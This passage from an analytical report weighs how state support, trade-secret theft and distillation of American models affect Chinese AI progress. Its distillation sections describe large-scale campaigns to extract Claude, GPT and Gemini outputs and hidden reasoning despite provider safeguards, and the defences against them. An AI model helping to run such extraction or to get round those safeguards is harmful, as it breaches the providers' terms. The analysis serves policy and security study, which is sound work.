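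Made in China 2025, a plan launched in 2015, aimed to modernise ten manufacturing sectors. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared how listed firms in the targeted sectors changed after the plan with how other listed firms changed. According to a summary of the study by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, the targeted firms were more productive and received more subsidies even before the plan. Simply comparing the two groups after 2015 would therefore have made the plan look more successful than it was.

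Targeted firms increased their research spending relative to their size, but their patents and productivity did not clearly rise. Their profits did not clearly improve either, according to *The actual effect of China's "Made in China 2025" initiative*, a VoxEU column by the researchers. Even the increase in research spending may be partly an accounting effect. Branstetter, Li and Ren cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that companies had relabelled other expenses as research to qualify for an earlier tax break.

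The plan was also a weak test of whether more money helps, because targeted firms received more subsidies for innovation but not more subsidies overall. The state seems to have changed the purpose of its support more than the amount. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the plan, which is questionable because one group was already ahead.

Beijing's own measure of success was whether China came to depend less on imports. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a slide deck published by the US Chamber of Commerce, concludes that the plan largely achieved this. It attributes much of the change to pressure on foreign companies, which moved production and research to China to keep their access to the market. The Chamber represents American businesses that object to such pressure. The slide deck's finding is consistent with Branstetter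 and Li's, because a country can make more of its own goods without its firms becoming more productive.

Firm-level studies cannot measure the total cost of this support to the economy. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost around 4% of China's economic output a year. They also calculated that these policies lower total factor productivity by about 1.2% because capital and labour end up in the wrong firms. The productivity estimate comes from an economic model and includes losses from this misallocation, but not the benefits of any technology that a favoured industry may develop later.

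Most of these studies define state support by what companies report, which leaves out much of what governments do. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) instead uses language models to classify the contents of government documents. This gives a fuller picture of the measures a firm was exposed to, but does not by itself solve the selection problem, because officials also choose which industries to write policies for.

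### Talent schemes

Evaluating a talent scheme involves selection on both sides, because officials choose which scientists to invite and the scientists decide whether to come. Scientists with the best prospects abroad have the most to lose by moving.

Shi, Liu and Wang studied the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruits early-career scientists from abroad, in a 2023 article in *Science*. The recruits were good researchers but generally not at the very top. After returning to China, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. The researchers attributed this to larger research budgets and teams. However, scientists who planned to build large laboratories may have been more likely to accept, and matching on past publications would not account for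 such plans.

If budgets and teams explain the gain, the programme worked more by giving capable people resources than by finding exceptional people. In AI, the equivalent resource would be compute. But the study measured papers from university laboratories, and commercial developers may publish little of what they know. It also did not follow the scientists' students, some of whom may have joined model developers. The effect on AI companies could therefore be larger than the effect on publications, or close to zero.

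Talent schemes of this kind also blur the distinction between state support and transfer, because they use public money to bring home skills that people learned abroad. The careers of the leading developers' founders are not evidence for or against such schemes, because a founder such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin could have returned from his American doctorate without one.

### Why the results differ

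The type of support probably matters most. Police contracts gave companies something they could not buy, whereas the listed companies that received cash already had money or could borrow it. A company that lacks one essential input gains a lot from receiving it and little from more of everything else. Contracts also require companies to deliver a working product, which many grants do not.

Age and size are also part of the explanation. Banks and investors know little about a young company, so a grant or a state shareholder can make more difference to it than to a large listed firm. Branstetter, Li and Ren report that many studies in other countries find that well-targeted subsidies raise small firms' productivity somewhat. But the better-designed Innofund study found no benefit for small Chinese technology firms. An average across small firms would also hide differences between them. VoxChina's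 *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* describes research on small and medium-sized technology companies, which found that those whose business fitted their comparative advantage filed more patents and received more citations to them than the rest.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Software releases and patents are outputs, while productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. A subsidised firm that uses 15% more workers and materials to produce 10% more has higher output but lower productivity. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found a similar pattern, in which subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology industries.

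Output is a better measure than productivity of how state support affects the pace of AI development. If the state paid for enough extra compute for a developer to reach a given capability six months earlier at twice the cost, productivity would fall, but the lag would still shorten by six months. Evidence that Chinese industrial policy is wasteful therefore does not show that it fails to speed up AI development. But the study of Made in China 2025 also found no clear rise in patents, so its disappointing result does not depend on using productivity as the measure.

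### How far this carries over to frontier models

None of the seven leading developers is in the data on cash subsidies. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, ByteDance has never listed its shares, and the other five companies did not exist in 2018. The data on government funds end in mid-2023, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were just starting. Made in China 2025 covered manufacturing. To apply these results to language models, an analyst has to argue that the same mechanism applies to them.

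The most positive result, on government data, is the hardest to apply to language models. In the simple theory set out by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, government data help a company only to the extent that private data cannot replace them. Street video has no good private substitute, but language models learn mainly from text, much of which anyone can collect from the internet. State archives might improve a model's knowledge of Chinese law or medicine, but that is a small part of general capability.

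Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* that censorship holds back Chinese research but that surveillance data might make up for it, and that China's chances in AI depended on whether progress came from larger datasets or from new ideas. Language models did need enormous datasets, but not the kind that surveillance produces, so the expected advantage for China largely does not apply.

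Compute is now the scarce input, and unlike police video, it cannot serve two purposes at once. A company that trains an algorithm on police video can use the same video for its next product. If a language model developer uses its chips for a government contract for a month, they are unavailable for research during that time. Government orders could therefore slow a developer down unless they bring in more chips than they use.

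Qian and colleagues offer a reason why compute subsidies might still help. In their theory, a subsidy under some conditions raises the profits of both the large model's provider and its business customers. The provider might spend the extra profit on its next model, though the theory doesn't cover that step.

Another obstacle is that studies of thousands of firms mostly estimate the effect on a typical firm, and a typical Chinese AI firm has no influence on the frontier. The lag depends on the country's best model. Investment in new technology tends to produce many failures and a few very large successes. If state funds made no difference to 99 firms out of 100 and turned the last into a world leader, the average effect would be close to nothing, yet China's best model would be much better.

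These outcomes also can't be converted into months of AI progress, because producing 20% more software products is not the same as progressing 20% faster. Versions of the same algorithm for shopping centres and airports count as two products. DeepSeek, which has only a handful of well-known models, would look like a minor firm by this measure.

Still, grants brought no clear gain in either the Innofund or the listed-company results, which cover firms of very different sizes. This gives some support to the view that ordinary subsidies do little for a frontier developer unless they relieve a particular shortage.

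A direct test would use data on the AI developers themselves. If cities introduced their compute vouchers at different times, an economist could compare how local companies' models improved before and after. But the vouchers are so small that even a good study would mostly measure their effect on models well behind the frontier. For state investment in the leading developers, there are only seven companies to compare, which is too few for any statistical method to estimate the effect reliably.

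## Court cases, intrusion reports and accusations of distillation

Evidence about technology taken from American companies consists of individual cases, and most of it comes from the alleged victims or their government. A company that publicly accuses a competitor chooses what evidence to release, and no defence lawyer can challenge it as one could in court. A theft affects the pace of frontier AI only if a leading developer got the material and could use it.

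### Convictions

In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as benefiting the People's Republic of China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that intent or knowledge, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He left the theft counts in place. Prosecutors can appeal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the standard they would have to meet as demanding.

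According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment alleged over 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. While Ding was still at Google, the Chinese company Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan, and prosecutors said its documents described plans to replicate and improve Google's computing platform for China. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

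Chhabria found that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding had already uploaded the files by then, so on the judge's reading the talent programme can't have prompted the copying. Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500.

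No published evidence traces Google's files to a Chinese frontier model. Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets, according to Courthouse News. He had a reason to claim this, but neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan is among China's leading developers. The files might have been valuable to developers who train on Huawei's chips, because they struggle to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and Google's software was built for the same kind of problem.

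In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the memory maker CXMT. South Korean prosecutors have said that CXMT used Samsung's methods to mass-produce a newer generation of memory. But CXMT has only just begun to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so the theft can hardly have sped up the Chinese models released so far. It could matter much more by 2028, when Huawei may depend on CXMT's output.

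### Intrusions and an alleged spy

An intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology, which Toner classes as algorithmic secrets. The New York Times disclosed the break-in in July 2024 and reported that OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Chinese developers still took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, so if any of them obtained OpenAI's secrets, the secrets did not help them catch up quickly.

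The theft from the data supplier Mercor in April 2026 may have been more useful to a competitor. Toner thinks much of the four terabytes stolen could probably be used to train advanced models. She does not name a culprit, but the thief's nationality may matter less than who ends up with a copy, because a thief can sell the same files many times. Models released from summer 2026 onwards could have used the data, but nothing published establishes that any did.

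Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is at the centre of one of the largest chip-smuggling investigations. American officials concluded that its controlling shareholder was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing while cultivating Nvidia's chief executive, according to a New York Times report relayed by Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. China denies that she was a spy, as Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* notes, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. The allegation is an official assessment reported by a newspaper, not a court verdict. Even if every allegation were true, the case would reveal little about model development, because it concerns access to Nvidia and its chips.

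### Model weights

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Toner's examples of secrets stolen from top firms include algorithms, chip technology and training data, but no weights.

Silence is weak evidence that no theft took place. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file. If it does notice, it has customers and investors to reassure, and an intelligence agency that learns of a theft may keep quiet to protect its sources. More than a year passed before the public heard about the intrusion at OpenAI. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that someone has stolen a frontier model, and thinks that a theft would have stayed secret with a probability of 70%. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the probability to

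(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15%

which is not much of a change. The 20% and the 70% are both guesses.

Chinese models themselves offer somewhat better evidence. A developer that had stolen an American model's weights could match that model as soon as it had the chips to run it, yet the best Chinese models trail by months. Nearly all of them are also open-weight, so anyone can inspect their size and design, and a disguised copy would risk discovery. A leading Chinese developer is therefore unlikely to have released a stolen model as its own. One could still be using a stolen model privately, for example to generate training data, which would leave no trace in the American company's records.

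### Distillation in Chinese papers

The best evidence that Chinese organisations train on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

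Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to write such plans itself.

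The researchers described this work themselves, so the evidence doesn't depend on an accuser's word. But their papers concern small models and narrow skills, and academics elsewhere do the same thing. The decision to publish also suggests that the researchers saw nothing to hide. Alibaba's paper shows that the company has distilled OpenAI's models, but not how much distillation contributed to its flagship models.

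A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive for economic reasons, because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and then reuse it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, distillation improves Chinese models but slows the developers' own progress, and would slow it more the longer they depended on it.

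### The American government's accusations

The strongest official accusation comes from the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and claim that it significantly reduces its time and cost.

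The agencies do not publish a measurement of the time saved. They base the phrase "critical core" on the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak argument because the volume of data is a poor measure of its effect. Ten billion tokens would be well under 1% of the several trillion words in a frontier model's training data. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, but establishing that takes an experiment. ByteDance is the only one of the seven leading developers that the agencies do not name, but it is not a reliable comparison, because its absence from an advisory is not evidence that it never distilled American models.

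The agencies also object that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data acquired by distillation. The fees for that data were probably small. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output in 2025, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. The stated cost also excludes the larger amount DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data by other means, which the agencies do not estimate.

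The timeline is the weakest part of the DeepSeek accusation. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table sorts the 12 models by release date.

| Release of the American model | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4 |
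| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

At least eight of the 12 models were not yet public when DeepSeek released R1, and three of those came out after the period the agencies give. The two unclear names do not exactly match any OpenAI product, but they may refer to GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and the small versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025).

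DeepSeek released revised versions of V3 in March, August and December 2025 and of R1 in May. The agencies may have meant these revisions, which could have used some of the later models. But the original R1 brought the gap between Chinese and American models down to three points on Epoch's index. The list is even less help in explaining how R1 learned to reason, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models and the list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 was competing with. DeepSeek may still have trained on o1's answers, as the Shanghai researchers did, but the advisory contains no evidence of it.

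The accusation against Moonshot is more specific and fits the dates better. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used the data only in the last weeks of K3's training, unless it had earlier access. That was enough time to improve particular skills but far too little to build the underlying model. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and build on. Because the list mixes permitted and forbidden sources, it is a poor guide to how much of the distillation was unauthorised.

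The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later that the government likely knew. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80%. Even if the government knew what the companies were doing, it may not have ordered or paid for it.

The documents Reuters reviewed support the weaker reading. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce compute needs. None of the government documents contains an instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output begins. They would have had less need to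 ask if they were carrying out a state plan.

In a White House memorandum of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale, but he named no companies. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said that this let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. His claim concerns cost and apparent performance, and gives little indication of how many months the developers saved.

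### What the American companies counted

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. The first appeared in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* on 23 February 2026. In June the company wrote to two American senators about Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware. In September it published a new count for Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company.

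| Accused company | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | about 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | over 23 million |

The counts do not match the companies' relative success, which is some evidence against distillation as the explanation for it. DeepSeek, whose R1 had alarmed American developers, accounts for less than 1% of the February total. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths, 80 times as many answers as DeepSeek, but did not end up with a better model. No MiniMax model was China's best at any date in the earlier comparison of capability scores. The counts are only a rough guide, because Anthropic can count only the use of its own models that it detects, and DeepSeek may have preferred another supplier.

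Some details in the February post are more persuasive than the totals. According to TechInformed, Anthropic said information attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but perhaps not so quickly and on such a scale.

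The companies also sought different skills. Moonshot's requests concerned coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, while MiniMax concentrated on coding and tools. DeepSeek's requests concerned basic logic and how to answer politically sensitive questions in a way that would satisfy censors, according to Dear Hueman. Chinese rules oblige public chatbots to avoid such topics, so DeepSeek may have collected some of this data to comply with them. Such data would get a product approved without making the model more capable.

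Outsiders can't check the counts because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also has to infer what each exchange was for, since engineers who use Claude to write software produce exchanges too. According to the September advisory, MiniMax staff used Anthropic's coding tool for their own programming as well as for distillation. The programming would have sped up MiniMax's development without putting Claude's answers into its next model. It would still have broken the rules if Anthropic had not allowed the company to use its service.

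On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memorandum to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. In September OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which is normally hidden. According to Lawfare, Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

All three accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Anthropic was asking the government for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese groups, which sell models at a fraction of Claude's price or give them away. An American developer has an interest in attributing those prices to theft. But by disclosing the copying, each company also admits to customers that it failed for a time to prevent it. The three companies also compete with one another, so their descriptions of similar behaviour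 lend the accusations some support. Together with the Chinese papers, these descriptions make widespread distillation close to certain. The accusers know far less about how the data affected the models trained on it, because the training happened inside the Chinese companies.

### Denials and counter-accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory within a day. It called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. This defence slightly weakens the denial, because a government that was sure its companies had not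 distilled American models would have less reason to argue that doing so was normal.

Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

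The charge of a double standard has some force. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted the irony of the company presenting itself as a victim. The double standard is relevant to who deserves sympathy, but not to how much time distillation saved.

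Moonshot disputes the importance of distillation for its best-known model, Kimi K3. It told Chinese media that the model's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a report by VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster. When American officials first accused Moonshot over K3 in July, several researchers said they saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The agencies' statement about Fable 5 data came seven weeks later and did not include the data these researchers would need to test it.

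People with inside knowledge disagreed about how much distillation mattered, and neither side offered a calculation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner, who has less at stake than either, told senators in April that several other factors were at least as important as distillation. Anthropic later published its figures for Alibaba and a second figure for Moonshot. These might have led her to put more weight on distillation, though they again only count exchanges, and her doubt was about how much the exchanges contributed.

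### Sanctions and legislation

By late November 2026 the American government had threatened more action against distillation than it had taken. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and export controls do not cover it. A breach of a provider's terms is a matter between companies unless a court also treats it as theft of trade secrets. Lawfare's commentators called the actions promised in the April memorandum underwhelming. The administration had mainly offered to share information and help companies coordinate their defences.

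In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign actors that extract key technical features from closed American models and to authorise sanctions against them, according to Even Keel News (2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Those on the list need a licence to obtain American technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

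The department had not used the list for this purpose by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Megaspeed, added on 23 November, was the first new entry since October 2025, so the department had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. In June, the administration had decided against listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Alibaba is contesting its inclusion on a separate American list of "Chinese military companies". It says the designation has no basis in fact or law, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

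The lack of sanctions is poor evidence that officials doubt their own claims, because trade diplomacy explains it at least as well. Without sanctions, no Chinese developer has yet had to answer the accusations in a proceeding where both sides present evidence.

### Delays after American companies tightened their defences

If distillation speeds up Chinese developers, they should slow down when it becomes harder. A rough test of this began in October 2026, when Anthropic introduced new safeguards that limit how much of Claude's reasoning users can extract. A month later, Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame. A person familiar with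 Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work too.

The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to direct evidence that unauthorised distillation affects the pace of Chinese AI, and it suggests the effect is modest. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The model was therefore at most two months late before the new American rule on rented chips caused further difficulty, and safeguards against distillation account for only part of that delay.

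The delay could understate the value of distillation, because GLM-5.5 may already contain what Z.AI learned from American models before the safeguards tightened. According to the September advisory, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. The delay could also overstate the value, since a team that loses a data source mid-project loses more time than one that never planned to use it. A company may also prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that has more ordinary causes. But people at an accused company gain little by admitting that it relied on distillation, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

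Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models, according to Constantin, because their latest releases are attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If they are nearly as useful for distillation, better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic will do little to hinder Moonshot until Google and Meta adopt similar ones. Counts of exchanges may also become less informative, because the three agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A developer could then collect as many answers as before but learn less from them.

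Kyle Chan, lead author of "Full Stack", told VOA that defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. He therefore expects these defences to slow the smaller releases between flagships, and limits on rented chips to slow the flagships. The first weeks did not quite fit this pattern, because Z.AI released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while the safeguards reportedly delayed its flagship, GLM-5.5. Flagships also go through post-training, and Z.AI may have released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap because GLM-5.5 was late.

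Later delays will be harder to interpret because the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, weeks after Anthropic's new safeguards, and affects the same companies. Moonshot, which trains on rented chips abroad, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to them. Z.AI is less exposed because it has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls behind in 2027 and Z.AI does not, the loss of compute would be the more likely cause, although the two companies also differ in their engineers and in which American models they can still access.

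## Training experiments on how much distillation saves

Companies that accuse a rival of distillation can count the questions it sent to their models, but only training experiments can show how much the answers helped. Companies and academics have run many such experiments, nearly all on models far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Training on a stronger model's answers can raise a weaker model's scores quickly and cheaply. But the closest comparison suggests that a competent developer can get most of the same gain without them, and none of the experiments measured how many months distillation saves.

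### What the student sees

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token it knows. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Its training minimises

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

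where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A company that uses a rival's commercial service sees only the text, not the probabilities behind each word. Suppose Claude gives "fever" a probability of 60% as the next word, "cough" 30% and everything else 10%. If the answer contains "fever", the student can only be trained to minimise −log q(fever), where q(fever) is the probability it gives that word, and it learns nothing about "cough". Over enough answers, the student learns the same thing as it would from the full probabilities, because "fever" turns up 60% of the time, but it learns more slowly. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says such text is better described as synthetic data, a term that also covers text from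 a developer's own models. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model.

### Where the answers enter training

A developer first pre-trains a model on trillions of words, then trains it to reproduce worked solutions in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers from a rival's model matter mainly in these two stages. The model also acquires its conversational style in them, which he thinks is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

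In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Z.AI's GLM-5 went through fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's outline of recent training recipes.

In the method that the French developer Mistral used for *Magistral* (2025), each attempt changes the model in proportion to

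reward of the attempt − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

Copied answers can't replace the student's own attempts, because the purpose is to correct the student's mistakes and a transcript from Claude contains none of them. Generating the attempts also uses more energy than any other part of post-training. It took 87% of the energy for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, according to a figure from Morrison and colleagues cited in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026).

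They can help it get started. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^16

or less than 2% when p is 0.1%, but 56% when p is 5%. A student that has already studied a teacher's solutions to similar problems will more often have something to learn from.

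A rival's model could also grade the student's attempts, and some of DeepSeek's requests to Claude were for grading. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Brand, Lambert dismissed this as far too expensive on a large scale, since a big run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts. But the cost may not be decisive. If each of 30 million attempts were 10,000 tokens long and the service charged $5 per million tokens read, grading them all would cost $1.5 million. Grading attempts at long agent tasks could cost ten times as much. Lambert's stronger objections are that the best commercial models are slow enough to hold up the run and that a developer's own specialised grader may do just as well.

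A newer technique, on-policy distillation, does bring the teacher into this last stage. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combined this with ordinary reinforcement learning in a small Qwen model. After an initial period, each training step took less time than without the teacher, because the student had learned the teacher's shorter reasoning style. The technique needs the teacher's probabilities, so a Chinese developer can use it with its own models or other open-weight models but not with Claude. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, identify a version with several teachers as the novelty of 2026. A Chinese developer that reports using distillation may therefore mean that it used its own models as teachers.

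### Scores of distilled models

DeepSeek used R1's output to fine-tune several smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens of that output, according to Epoch AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (postgraduate science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
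|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, so easy tests like MATH exaggerate how much a student has absorbed. Even the largest student, with 32 billion parameters, was nine points short of R1 on GPQA. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, but it has nearly 700 billion in all, which gives it far more room to store knowledge.

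These scores don't measure how well the student models would have done without R1. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares distilled models with the standard versions of the same models.

| Model | GPQA, standard | GPQA, distilled | AIME, standard | AIME, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 65.2 | 22.5 | 70.0 |
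| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | 76.0 | 86.0 |

Meta's two Llama models had never learned to reason at length, and training on R1's solutions improved them greatly. Qwen3 could already reason, and distillation from a later, stronger version of R1 raised its AIME score by ten points but didn't raise its GPQA score. The leading Chinese developers now have models that can already reason, as Qwen3 could, so the large early gains are a poor guide to how much these developers still gain from distillation.

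Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, conclude that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training one from scratch. They compare 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations for distilling Qwen3 8B with 1.7 × 10²⁴ for originally training it. But the distilled model is the original Qwen3 8B with extra training, so producing it required both amounts. Distillation increased the total compute by 0.05% and didn't replace any of the original training.

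Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to match the scores of models distilled from R1. It would need several times as much for GPQA and at least a hundred times as much for MATH. Because these results are so far apart, Epoch suspects that they depend on the benchmark, so it looked for evidence covering a wider range of skills.

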